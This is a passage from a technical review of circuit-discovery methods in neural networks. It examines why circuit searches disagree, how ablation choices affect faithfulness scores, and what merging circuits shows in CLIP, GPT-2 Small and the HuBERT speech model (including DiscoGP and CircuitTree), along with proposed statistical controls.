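Redundancy and noise can produce the same similarity between circuits. Suppose a circuit has 300 edges, 200 of which every search finds. If the other 100 each come from a separate OR gate with two inputs, and the search picks an input at random, two searches will share about 250 edges out of 350, a similarity of 0.71. Now suppose there are no OR gates, but another 200 edges have effects so close to the threshold that each has a 50% chance of being in the circuit. The average circuit still has 300 edges, and two searches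 still share about 250 out of 350.

Searches agree more when they use more photographs, but this does not settle the matter either. We would expect it if noise caused the disagreements, because the random error in an edge's average effect shrinks by a factor of four between 8 photographs and 128, so fewer edges end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Better averages would also lead the search to choose the same input to an OR gate more often, so searches could agree perfectly even if the gate had redundant inputs.

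The attention heads are just as ambiguous. Each layer has twelve heads but only one MLP block, so there are more heads that could replace one another. A single head may also have a smaller effect, which would put it closer to the threshold.

The results of the 20 searches could separate the two explanations. If two edges are inputs to an OR gate, each circuit should contain exactly one of them. Two unrelated edges, each with a 50% chance of being selected, would show this pattern in all 20 searches only about once in a million times. Another test would be to remove the two edges from the full model, separately and together. If they belong to an OR gate, removing either one should have little effect, but removing both should have a large one. Żukowska and colleagues describe neither test. I suspect both explanations are partly right, but the published figures don't show in what proportion.

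A greedy search can find different circuits even with the same data. Chen, Jin and colleagues kept ACDC's threshold fixed and changed only the order in which it tested the attention heads within each layer. On the name-completion task, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it is hard to argue that any one of these circuits is the right one.

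*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the CLIP study, tries to make the result of a search provably stable. As Żukowska and colleagues describe it, the method guarantees that a limited number of changes to the dataset will not alter whether a neuron is in the circuit. It relies on randomised smoothing, a technique that runs a procedure on many randomly altered versions of its input and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no small change to the input would overturn it. This guarantee addresses noise from the choice of images but not redundancy, since a search that always keeps A₁ and drops A₂ is stable and still misses half of the OR gate.

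### What the missing edges carry

The choice of ablation affects both which circuit a search finds and how well a circuit scores. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the details of the ablation, and that a circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual inputs.

Newer results show how large the effect can be. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used values from corrupted inputs to find its circuits, then tested the same circuits with different values on the edges outside them. When those values also came from corrupted inputs, the circuits in the four larger models scored 88–96% on average. With mean ablation, average scores across all five models ranged from 14% to 68%. With zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance.

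Chen, Jin and colleagues compared two types of ablation during the search. ACDC's circuits had 353 edges on average with corrupted inputs and about 2,195 with zeros at the same threshold, though only 302 of the latter appeared in every run. The circuits found with zeros are probably larger because zeros remove information that later components need, such as the general structure of the sentence, so the circuit has to supply it, while corrupted inputs still provide much of it.

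The same reasoning applies to photographs. When the baseline is an object-free photograph, a zebra circuit in CLIP only has to add enough to an ordinary view of a savannah for CLIP to output "zebra". A union of two circuits also relies on the baseline, so its success would not show that the union could work by itself.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A union of nodes would benefit in the same way, but the CLIP unions avoid this because they contain only selected edges.

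### Consequences for unions

Low overlap between circuits is hard to interpret because circuits are not unique. Suppose CLIP has an OR gate that responds to any object in the foreground, and classifying both zebras and churches depends on it. The zebra search happens to keep input A₁, and the church search happens to keep input A₂. The two circuits then share no edge at this gate, although both classes use the same mechanism. Their union restores both inputs and works well, and it would be easy to mistake that success for evidence of two separate mechanisms.

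It also complicates the choice of a stricter rule for pooling edges. Leaving out edges that appear in only some of the searches makes sense if their effects are close to the threshold, but if they are alternative routes, it understates what zebras and churches share. The right rule depends on why the searches disagree, and nobody has established that for CLIP.

Tests that remove a circuit have a related weakness. If the search found only one of two routes, the model can still use the other, and the function survives. Some of Lepori and colleagues' removal tests may have failed for this reason. A function with a second route could still be separable from other functions, but showing this would require removing both routes.

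This does not make the circuits arbitrary. In CLIP, circuits for one class resemble one another more than they resemble circuits for other classes, and in Pythia each of the 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size. A class could also have many interchangeable circuits and still be separable from other classes. Any zebra circuit should then combine well with any church circuit, whichever two the searches returned. If all eight unions that Żukowska and colleagues formed for each pair of classes did about equally well, the result does not depend on a lucky choice of circuits. If some worked and others failed, the success of any one union depends partly on which circuits the search returned.

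## What a working union proves and which controls would prove more

If all 360 unions in the CLIP study classified their two classes well, whichever circuits the searches had returned, this would be little evidence about whether CLIP has separable mechanisms. The way Żukowska and colleagues chose and merged the circuits almost guarantees such a result, and one further assumption, unrelated to how CLIP is organised, is enough to guarantee it.

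### From working parts to a working union

Take the circuits for tench and churches.

1. Each circuit correctly names more than 80% of the photographs of its own class, because the researchers discarded any circuit that did not.
2. Merging only adds edges, each of which restores a signal from the real photograph.
3. Adding every edge in the graph gives the full model, which already recognises both classes.
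4. Assume that no edge added along the way turns a right answer into a wrong one.
5. Then the union is right about every tench that the tench circuit got right, and about every church that the church circuit got right.

Let $\mathrm{acc}_A(C)$ be the accuracy of circuit $C$ on photographs of class A. With equal numbers of photographs from classes A and B, step 5 means that

$$\mathrm{acc}(A \cup B) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{acc}_A(A) + \mathrm{acc}_B(B)}{2} \;>\; 0.8.$$

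If the assumption in step 4 holds, the union has to score above 80% whether the two circuits share no edges or are identical, so the score does not distinguish these cases.

But the assumption is false in general. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. On 24% of the sentences, the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so restoring all the missing edges would lower the score on those sentences. The circuit's faithfulness also did not decline steadily when they removed its own edges in stages.

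A union can fail even though both of its circuits work. If it scores well below the average of its parts, the circuits interfere with each other. If it does not, the interference is weak. Weak interference would be informative about CLIP, since some of the string circuits that Mondorf and colleagues merged lost much of their performance. But it would not show a new ability, because the full model could already tell the classes apart.

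### What the readout adds

The readout compares tench with churches using text vectors that the circuits leave intact, so no edge in the union has to make that comparison. The tench circuit probably also ranked tench above church on most photographs of tench before the circuits were combined. It must have done so if the accuracy filter used all 1,000 ImageNet labels, because a photograph of a tench then counted as correct only when "tench" scored higher than every other label, including "church". The union only has to preserve that ranking and the opposite one on photographs of churches.

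Researchers could measure the readout's contribution by running the tench and church union on photographs of golf balls and parachutes. The tench and church searches selected no edges for these two classes, so if the union still separates them, its edges must carry fairly general information about images.

### Coexistence, separability and interaction

A working union could support three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that two mechanisms coexist, running in the same circuit without disrupting each other. The next is that they are separable, which requires that removing one disables its own function and leaves the other intact, as in Lepori and colleagues' double test. The strongest is that they interact to do something neither does alone.

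Even a perfect score on two-class classification cannot support the claim about interaction, because each photograph shows only one of the two classes and needs only one of the two circuits. In an ideal union, the church edges would have no effect on a photograph of a tench, so the closer a union comes to this ideal, the less its circuits interact.

A test of interaction needs a task to which both circuits must contribute, such as the echo operation that a union of the repeat and reverse circuits could perform. It also needs four measurements on that task: the union, each circuit alone, and the edges that the circuits share. If $s(C)$ is the score of circuit $C$, the interaction is

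$$I = s(A \cup B) - s(A) - s(B) + s(A \cap B).$$

$I$ is zero if the edges found only in A raise the score by the same amount whether or not the edges found only in B are present. For echo, the two circuits scored 6% and 0%, and their union scored 78%. The score of the shared neurons is unknown, but if it were also 0%, $I$ would be 72 points.

Even a value that large could be misleading, because accuracy counts the right answer only when it ranks first. Two circuits might each raise its score by half the amount needed, so that neither gets it to first place alone but both together do. Accuracy would then jump even though the circuits' contributions simply add up. Calculating $I$ from the raw score of the right answer avoids this problem.

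### Two mechanisms in one circuit

The best evidence on coexistence comes from language models. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested pairs of tasks drawn from a set of four: completing a sentence with the right name, recalling which object is in which box (entity binding), adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. For each pair, they searched for one circuit on each task alone and one on a mixture of both tasks' examples, using 600 examples per search in most cases.

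Each circuit kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores, so the mixed circuit had no more edges than the others. The researchers then tested all three circuits on 200 new examples of each task. They measured faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. The full model scores 1 and the model with no clean edges scores 0. A circuit can score above 1 or below 0. The table shows five of their 20 comparisons, with faithfulness on the first task before the slash and on the second after it.

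| Tasks | Model and search method | Circuit for first task | Circuit for second task | Mixed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, entity binding | Llama 3.1 8B, EAP-IG | 0.92 / −0.17 | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Addition, sequences | Llama 3.1 8B, EAP-IG | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| Names, sequences | GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG | 0.63 / 0.24 | −0.47 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Entity binding, sequences | Qwen2.5 7B, EAP-IG | 0.80 / 0.26 | −0.02 / 0.62 | 1.25 / 0.50 |
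| Addition, entity binding | Llama 3.1 8B, EAP | 0.92 / −0.13 | 0.02 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.08 |

In most pairs, the mixed circuit did both tasks about as well as each separate circuit did its own, while the separate circuits did poorly on each other's tasks. Rai and colleagues conclude that a search can combine two mechanisms in one circuit, and that the circuit's faithfulness does not reveal this. They also report an exception, in the last row, where the mixed circuit mostly failed at one of the tasks. Some separate circuits also did fairly well on the other task. The sequence circuit in Llama reached 0.55 on addition, so those two tasks may share some of their mechanisms.

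The names and sequences row is another counterexample to the assumption that added edges never hurt. With no clean edges, GPT-2 Small scores 0 on names by definition. Giving it clean signals along the sequence circuit's edges lowered the score to −0.47. This drop disappeared in the mixed circuit.

Rai and colleagues also found that between 88% and 99% of the edges in the mixed circuits belonged to at least one of the two separate circuits, which they take as evidence that the mixed circuit combines components of both mechanisms. Much of this overlap follows from how the search works. As with the mixed batches in CLIP, an edge's score on an even mixture is roughly the mean of its scores on the two tasks. To enter the mixed circuit without being in either separate one, an edge would have to score fairly well on both tasks but just miss the top 5% on each. Few edges will do that, whatever mechanisms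 the model uses.

In the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding in the first row, 28% of edges were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. Since all the circuits have the same number of edges, the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it does addition as well as the addition circuit. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary, at least when the other edges were present.

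A class circuit might also contain several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues compared variants of a single task, such as sentences with two or three names, both circuits worked on the other variant's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one did. The search for a tench circuit averages over 128 photographs, some of which may show the fish in water and others in someone's hands. If CLIP handles these differently, the tench circuit combines two mechanisms before anyone merges it with another circuit.

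Edge overlap would not have revealed these failures. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Testing whether a tench circuit works on churches therefore requires running it on church images.

### What each view predicts

The table lists controls for a union of classes A and B. The last column's predictions are about how much results vary between searches, so they can be correct together with those in either of the other two columns.

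| Control | If parts are separable | If classes share most computation | If circuits depend on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circuit edges | Near guessing, unless the background helps | Same | Same |
| Each circuit alone on both classes | Good on its own class, poor on the other | Good on both | Accuracy on the other class varies between searches |
| Union of two unrelated classes | Near the score with no edges | Almost as good as the union of A and B | Varies with the circuits used |
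| Two circuits for A | No gain on B | Good on B as well | Gain on A from backup routes |
| Only the edges that A and B share | Poor | Almost as good as the union | May fail even if the mechanism is shared |
| Random edges matched by layer and type | Poor | Better, if most edges help every class | Some sets may work by chance |
| Full model without the edges exclusive to A | Fails on A, unchanged on B | Little change on either | Backup routes may preserve A |
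| Two similar classes | Depends on the few exclusive edges | Either circuit alone does about as well | Exclusive edges may only reflect different searches |
| More than two classes | Each circuit adds one class | The first few circuits are enough for all classes | More circuits help even if all are for one class |
| 1,000 labels instead of two | The right union gains a larger lead over an unrelated one | Both unions drop by similar amounts | The lead varies with the circuits used |

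A run with no circuit edges measures how much the background alone favours the right label. Only the part of a union's score above this baseline can come from its edges.

Removing the edges exclusive to A is only worth doing in the full model, where it shows whether class A depends on those edges when every alternative is available. Removing them from the union leaves exactly circuit B, so the result repeats the test of B alone. Combining two circuits for A complements the full-model test because it produces a set of edges almost as large as a real union, with nothing from the search for B.

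### Random edges are a weak comparison

The CLIP study compared its unions with random sets of edges, but matched only the number of edges. The graph's structure makes that baseline easy to beat. In a graph with twelve layers of twelve heads, 1,872 of the 2,041 edges start at attention heads and only 25 start at the image. If every component recomputes its output, the real photograph can enter the network only through those 25. A random set of 200 edges includes two or three of them on average, but about 8% of such sets include none, and the model then classifies the object-free copy regardless of how many other edges the set has.

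Many of the remaining edges in a random set also lead nowhere, because no other edge in the set continues their path to the output. If a union beats such a set, that shows only that connected paths work better than broken ones. Drawing as many edges of each type from each layer as the union has would fix the shortage of edges from the input, but would still leave some paths broken. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues avoided broken paths by building their random circuits from complete paths between input and output.

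Even random circuits built from complete paths are a fairly easy baseline to beat. The circuits for completing names and for choosing a later year were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of GPT-2 Small's edges. A large random circuit can still miss a few edges that the task requires, and a circuit search will nearly always keep those edges.

Comparisons with random circuits also need to account for size. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for name circuits under thousands of combinations of reasonable settings. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that contribute most. Two discovered circuits produced different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random edge sets with the same mixture of sizes, so the discovered circuits looked less consistent than random ones. But among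 circuits of equal size, the figures were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Large random sets had lowered the overall random figure because they touch every component and all produce the same statement.

A union usually has more edges than either of its circuits, and unions of dissimilar classes have the most. A comparison that pools all 45 class pairs could therefore mix the effects of union size with the effects of class. Comparing each union with edge sets of the same size would avoid this.

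### A union that scores 88%

As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers test several sets of edges on 200 photographs of tench and 200 of churches, with those two labels as the only choices.

| Edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random, equal in number to the union | 61% |
| Union of gas pump and golf ball circuits | 85% |
| Union of tench and church circuits | 88% |
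| All | 98% |

About nine tenths of the union's gain does not depend on having circuits for the classes being tested. On tench and churches, the union of circuits for those two classes gains 33 points over the floor, and the union of circuits for gas pumps and golf balls gains 30. The first, second and fourth rows alone would make the result look strong, because the matching union beats random edges by 27 points and comes within ten points of the full model.

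Even the remaining three points, or 12 of the 400 photographs, could be due to chance. If the right union correctly classifies 30 photographs that the unrelated union misses, and the unrelated union correctly classifies 18 that the right union misses, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. A 95% interval then runs from slightly below zero to a little over six points.

CLIP could still have parts specific to tench. To choose between "tench" and "church", the model only needs to tell something like an animal from a building, and many circuits might restore that ability. With 1,000 labels, it also has to distinguish tench from other fish. If the union of the tench and church circuits then scored 80% and the unrelated union 30%, the tench and church circuits would be contributing something specific that the two-label test did not detect. A general pathway would better explain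 scores of 80% and 78%.

The 88% would have been strong evidence if the unrelated union had scored 57%, because circuits for other classes would then have produced only two of the 33 points gained.

### New photographs and repeated searches

All of these comparisons should use photographs that were not used in the search. A search that makes about 2,000 decisions on 128 photographs will keep some edges that happen to help with those photographs but few others. Keeping only the circuits that score above 80% makes this worse if the scores come from the same photographs. Żukowska and colleagues do not say whether the union test used separate photographs.

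Rai and colleagues kept their test examples separate and also estimated how much a score varies by chance. They drew two random samples, with replacement, from the 200 test examples and calculated the same circuit's faithfulness on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 points, and they counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if its shortfall was larger than the floor. This rule is cautious because they compared both circuits on the same examples, so an unusually hard example tends to lower both scores and that part of the noise cancels out.

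Chance also affects the search, because small fluctuations in the scores decide which borderline edges pass the threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that this affects any method that averages importance scores over a limited dataset and then applies a threshold. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a different way of scoring edges. The resulting circuits overlapped across new data samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness.

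*Certified Circuits* reports much higher stability. Over 40 runs on each of 100 ImageNet classes, two circuits for the same class had an average similarity of 0.973. These runs appear to have used the same photographs and varied only the random alterations that the method applies to them, so the figure does not measure stability across different photographs. The method also abstains on components close to the cut-off, where searches would disagree most.

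When searches disagree, *CIRCUS* (2026) uses the disagreement to judge how stable each edge is. It runs the search under many settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. To test a union, one could merge only the core edges of two classes, then add the contingent edges and measure the change in accuracy. If accuracy hardly changed, the contingent edges would matter little. A large rise would suggest that they might include routes that the union depends on, even if they are noise for any single search.

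Repeated searches also affect how to count the evidence, because the unions share circuits. The 360 unions in the CLIP study each combine two of the 200 or fewer circuits that passed the filter, so each circuit appears in at least 3.6 unions on average. One poor tench circuit could lower several scores. To estimate the uncertainty, one should resample the circuits and recalculate their unions, because resampling the unions as though they were independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Mahale follows the same principle when comparing pairs of circuits.

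### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the usual criteria for circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower, within ten percentage points of half the time.
- **Independence:** after one removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should carry no information about the full model's scores.
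- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To learn how much a useless edge matters, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed every test. None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The circuit for continuing repeated text, in a small two-layer model, passed the other two tests. The name and later-year circuits in GPT-2 Small passed none, and removing about 20% of the name circuit's edges and 50% of the later-year circuit's had little effect on faithfulness. They describe the circuit that completes Python documentation inconsistently, calling it minimal in the main text but reporting in the appendix that fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished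 from useless ones.

Two further tests compare a circuit with random circuits instead of with an ideal. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it must beat at least 96 to pass. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed this test when the random circuits were drawn from edges outside the circuit being tested, and three passed when they were drawn from the whole model.

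The removal results are a reason for caution about using corrupted inputs, as the CLIP study does. For the name and later-year circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This did not happen when the researchers replaced signals with zeros, and they suspect that the corrupted examples are partly responsible. For a union, a large drop in accuracy after removing the tench edges might therefore come partly from how the remaining edges respond to a mixture of real and object-free signals.

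The sufficiency test would suit unions well if the reference circuits were unions of circuits for other classes instead of random paths. Imagenette has eight classes besides tench and church, which make 28 unrelated pairs. With one union per pair, the test would narrowly fail even if the right union beat all 28, because a union that beats unrelated ones only 90% of the time would have a $0.9^{28}$, or 5.2%, chance of doing the same, just above the 5% threshold. Using several circuits per class would provide more unions, though they would not be independent.

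Separability needs a different kind of test, because it predicts that removing the tench edges won't reduce performance on churches. Finding no significant change is weak evidence for this, since a test on a small set of photographs can easily miss a real loss. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their equivalence and independence tests, which a circuit passes unless they detect a problem. A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a loss on churches would count as damage, say two percentage points, and accept separability only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit.

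## What happens when circuits from different tasks are merged

Żukowska and colleagues only plot the accuracies of their CLIP unions, but researchers working on language and speech have published numbers for theirs. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) merged pairs of circuits from GPT-2 Small. The unions could still do both tasks, though usually a little worse than the separate circuits. In a speech model, plain unions did so much worse than separate circuits that researchers developed a different way of merging.

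### Pruning weights and edges together

Yu and colleagues' search method, DiscoGP, selects both the edges that determine where a component's output goes and the individual weights that determine what the component computes. Two circuits can therefore contain the same attention head but use different weights inside it.

DiscoGP gives each weight and edge an adjustable number $l_i$. At every training step, it adds random noise from a logistic distribution to $l_i$ and keeps the weight or edge if the result is positive. The probability of keeping it is therefore the sigmoid $\sigma(l_i)$. The average of $\sigma(l_i)$ is the expected share of weights and edges in the circuit, and DiscoGP penalises this average to keep the circuit small. An abrupt choice between keeping and dropping has no useful gradient, so DiscoGP calculates gradients as if the choice were a smooth function of $l_i$.

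The search also rewards a circuit for giving the same answers as the full model and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do better than chance. The second reward should lead DiscoGP to include redundant routes rather than just one. It doesn't guarantee this, since Chen, Jin and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits using the same rewards plus their penalty for overlap.

Yu and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, arguing that signals from corrupted sentences would still carry a lot of information about the task. On their grammar tasks, these signals had an average cosine similarity of 0.907 with the clean signals, compared with 0.582 for a random baseline. This similarity doesn't prove that task information survives, because much of a signal could be the same for any sentence. But using zeros makes the union test stricter than in CLIP, where the edges outside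 the union still supply the photograph's background.

### Fifteen unions in GPT-2

The six grammar tasks come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In two tasks, GPT-2 must choose the right pronoun, such as "herself" rather than "themselves" after "Susan revealed". In the other four, it must choose between a singular and a plural noun, such as "sketch" or "sketches" after "Raymond is selling this". These four differ in whether the noun is irregular and whether an adjective comes before it. Guessing would score 50% on every task.

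Yu and colleagues tested each of the 15 possible unions on both of its tasks. The unions' accuracy ranged from 80.3% to 100%, compared with 94.7% to 100% for the separate circuits. The table shows average changes in accuracy across these 30 results, relative to the separate circuit for the same task.

| Task tested | Circuit added | Average change in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | Other pronoun circuit | −3.5 | −5.0 to −2.0 |
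| Pronoun | Noun circuit | −9.6 | −19.7 to −5.4 |
| Noun | Pronoun circuit | +0.8 | −4.1 to +5.0 |
| Noun | Other noun circuit | −2.4 | −5.7 to −0.5 |

Accuracy fell in 26 of the 30 cases, but by much less than the worst losses in the string-edit unions of Mondorf and colleagues. The largest drop came from merging the circuit for singular and plural pronouns with the circuit for irregular nouns. Accuracy on the pronouns fell from 100% to 80.3%, losing about two fifths of the pronoun circuit's advantage over guessing. On the nouns, the merged circuit scored 100%, up from 95.3% for the noun circuit alone.

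So two circuits can usually coexist in GPT-2, with some interference. These results are not evidence of new abilities, because the full model already gets nearly all of the sentences right. It is also unclear what the noun circuits gained from merging, because Yu and colleagues do not report how each circuit performs alone on the other tasks. A pronoun circuit may already be able to do part of the noun tasks, because choosing between "herself" and "themselves" requires tracking singular and plural, as does choosing between "sketch" and "sketches".

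The overlap between circuits depends strongly on whether one counts edges or weights. The two pronoun circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 18.3% in edges but only 0.91% in weights. Random selections of the sizes Yu and colleagues report would have similarities of about 1.3% in edges and 0.7% in weights. The pronoun circuits therefore share many edges, but hardly more weights than chance would produce.

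Yu and colleagues conjecture that edges guide how the model performs a task, while weights store the information it needs. The low overlap in weights could also arise because many weights are interchangeable, in which case two searches for the same task might find circuits that overlap just as little. Yu and colleagues ran each search five times but do not compare the resulting circuits. Whatever the reason, low overlap in weights could cause interference inside a component, because if two circuits use the same attention head with different weights, their union runs that head with a combination of weights that neither search tested.

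### Why plain unions failed in a speech model

*CircuitTree* describes a much larger merger, of 39 circuits from HuBERT, a transformer that turns recorded speech into vectors. Each circuit detects one phoneme, a distinct speech sound, and together they cover 15 vowels and 24 consonants of English. The recordings are 10,329 syllables from 20 speakers, and each syllable has one consonant and one vowel, in either order. For each phoneme, the researchers trained a linear layer on top of HuBERT to predict whether the phoneme is present, then froze the layer and used DiscoGP to find the circuit.

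The first experiments used pairs of vowels. Each circuit produced a confidence score and had its own threshold, set with validation data. The system chose the vowel whose score exceeded its threshold by more, or "other" if neither score exceeded its threshold. For every pair, running the two circuits separately worked substantially better than running their plain union.

The researchers give two reasons. They call the first density domination. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so a union consists mostly of the denser circuit and behaves like it. The second is direct conflict, where a weight or edge that one circuit needs harms the other. This can happen even if the two circuits are the same size.

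To correct for density, they multiply the weights from each circuit by a factor. If $d_1, \dots, d_N$ are the shares of one matrix that the $N$ circuits keep, the factor for circuit $i$ is

$$c_i = \frac{(d_1 d_2 \cdots d_N)^{1/N}}{d_i},$$

with a lower limit of 0.05 and an upper limit of 5. The numerator is the geometric mean of the densities. If one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix and the other keeps 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so the first circuit's weights triple and the second's shrink to a third.

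After rescaling, the merged network is no longer strictly a part of HuBERT, because some of its weights have values that HuBERT never had. Csordás and colleagues avoided rescaling in their searches for this reason. If a rescaled union works, the rescaling may account for part of its performance.

The GPT-2 results do not fit density domination well. The pronoun circuits kept about 1.4–1.6% of the weights and the noun circuits only 0.2–0.5%, so the pronoun circuits were roughly three to eight times as dense. If the denser circuit dominated, accuracy should have fallen most on the noun tasks. Instead, accuracy on the pronoun tasks fell by an average of 9.6 points when noun circuits were added, while accuracy on the noun tasks rose slightly.

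The thresholds might explain some of the difference between the two models. GPT-2 only has to score the right word above the wrong one, so raising both scores equally does no harm. A phoneme detector's confidence has to fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold. Adding weights could raise or lower that confidence on every recording, causing more mistakes even if the detector still ranked the recordings correctly. Setting new thresholds for the plain unions would test this, but *CircuitTree* doesn't report doing so.

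### Merging one matrix at a time

To deal with direct conflicts, the researchers merge only the matrices that the circuits can share without much loss. Each circuit consists of 193 masks: 144 for matrices of weights and vectors of biases, and 49 for groups of edges. The merging procedure is as follows:

1. Measure how well each circuit detects its own phoneme, using the F1 score, which falls both when a detector misses the phoneme and when it raises false alarms.
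2. Take the next mask, working from the input towards the output, and give every circuit the rescaled union of their masks at that point.
3. Measure every circuit again.
4. Keep the shared mask if no circuit's F1 has fallen by more than 0.02. Otherwise, go back to the separate masks.
5. Move on to the next mask.

For more than two phonemes, the order of merging matters. A linear schedule adds one phoneme at a time to a growing group. A balanced schedule merges single circuits into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on. A third schedule always merges the two most similar groups.

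The researchers record the results in a binary tree called a CircuitTree. Each original circuit is a leaf, and each branching point lists the masks that everything below it can share. If two vowels share a mask successfully but a later attempt to share it with a third fails, the first two can keep sharing it. A method without this record would return all three to their separate masks. The mask for a given vowel is the first shared version on the path from the root to its leaf.

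The table shows how accurately the system identified the vowel in a syllable, out of all 15.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Linear schedule | 77.9% |
| Balanced schedule | 81.8% |
| Most similar first | 82.2% |
| Full HuBERT, as *CircuitTree* reports it | 86.4% |

The balanced schedule loses only half a point compared with the separate circuits. For 15 vowels, it needs 59 evaluations per mask, compared with 119 for the linear schedule.

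*CircuitTree* does not explain why the linear schedule is less accurate. Small losses may build up, since the first vowel goes through 14 mergers in the linear schedule but at most four in the balanced one. According to the text, each circuit is compared with its unmerged performance, which would limit the total loss. But the algorithm as printed seems to measure the starting score again at every merger, so each merger could lower F1 by another 0.02.

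The small loss under the balanced schedule is weak evidence that the circuits are compatible, because the procedure rejects any merger that causes a larger loss. The share of rejected mergers is better evidence of interference. In the final system, only 30.3% of the masks are common to all the phonemes in a group, so most attempts to share a mask across the whole group failed at some point. This measure is also imperfect, because the procedure may reject a later mask that does little harm by itself if sharing the early masks has already used up most of the 0.02 allowance.

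*CircuitTree* also reports that 99.5% of the masks are at least partially shared. A mask presumably counts as partially shared if any two phonemes in a group use a common version of it. That version is the union of their original masks, which may have had no weights in common. The figure therefore measures how much the circuits can share masks and still work, not how many weights HuBERT itself reuses across phonemes.

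### Did the search find these circuits or create them?

The comparison with the full model needs a correction, because the 86.4% accuracy that *CircuitTree* cites for that model was measured on training data. The figure comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), which reports 79.8% on test data. The merged vowel circuits were therefore probably slightly better than the full model on new recordings, though the two studies may have divided the recordings differently.

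If part of HuBERT recognises vowels better than the whole model, the search probably added something. The effect was even clearer when Wei and colleagues used DiscoGP to find single circuits that distinguish all 15 vowels. In HuBERT, such a circuit reached 89.2% on test data. In Wav2Vec 2.0, another speech model, the circuit scored 85.6% and the full model 55.3%. A circuit that scores 30 points higher than its model is useful, but it doesn't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the masks add trainable parameters, which let the search adapt the model, somewhat as fine-tuning would.

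Their control experiment shows how much the search can add to accuracy. They ran DiscoGP on an untrained HuBERT with random weights, and the circuit it found still identified 77.3% of the vowels in the test data. Guessing among the 15 vowels would score about 7%. For the 24 consonants, the random model's circuit reached 57.4%, compared with 79.4% for the trained model's.

Wei and colleagues conclude from these gaps that the circuits reflect computation learned in pretraining. The gaps show that pretraining helps, but for vowels, the search could produce most of the performance without pretraining. Lepori and colleagues relied on removal tests because of the same problem.

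This matters for *CircuitTree* because its 39 circuits come from the same search method. *CircuitTree* reports no control with random weights for the circuits or their merger. If circuits from a HuBERT with random weights merged just as well, the success would reflect how flexible the masks are and would be little evidence that HuBERT has a separable part for each phoneme.

### Where the syllable is put together

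The main claim of *CircuitTree* is that merged circuits can transcribe syllables, which none of the 39 circuits can do individually. The system first uses another circuit, also found with DiscoGP, to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. It then uses one tree to identify the vowel and another to identify the consonant, and puts the two answers into a fixed template. With merged circuits, it transcribes 64.8% of syllables correctly, which is a good result because 24 consonants and 15 vowels in either order allow 720 possible answers.

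But the ability to transcribe syllables comes from the circuit that determines the order, the rule that compares confidences, and the template. It doesn't depend on merging, because the same system scores 66.0% with separate circuits. Merging the circuits preserves the ability but lowers the score by 1.2 points.

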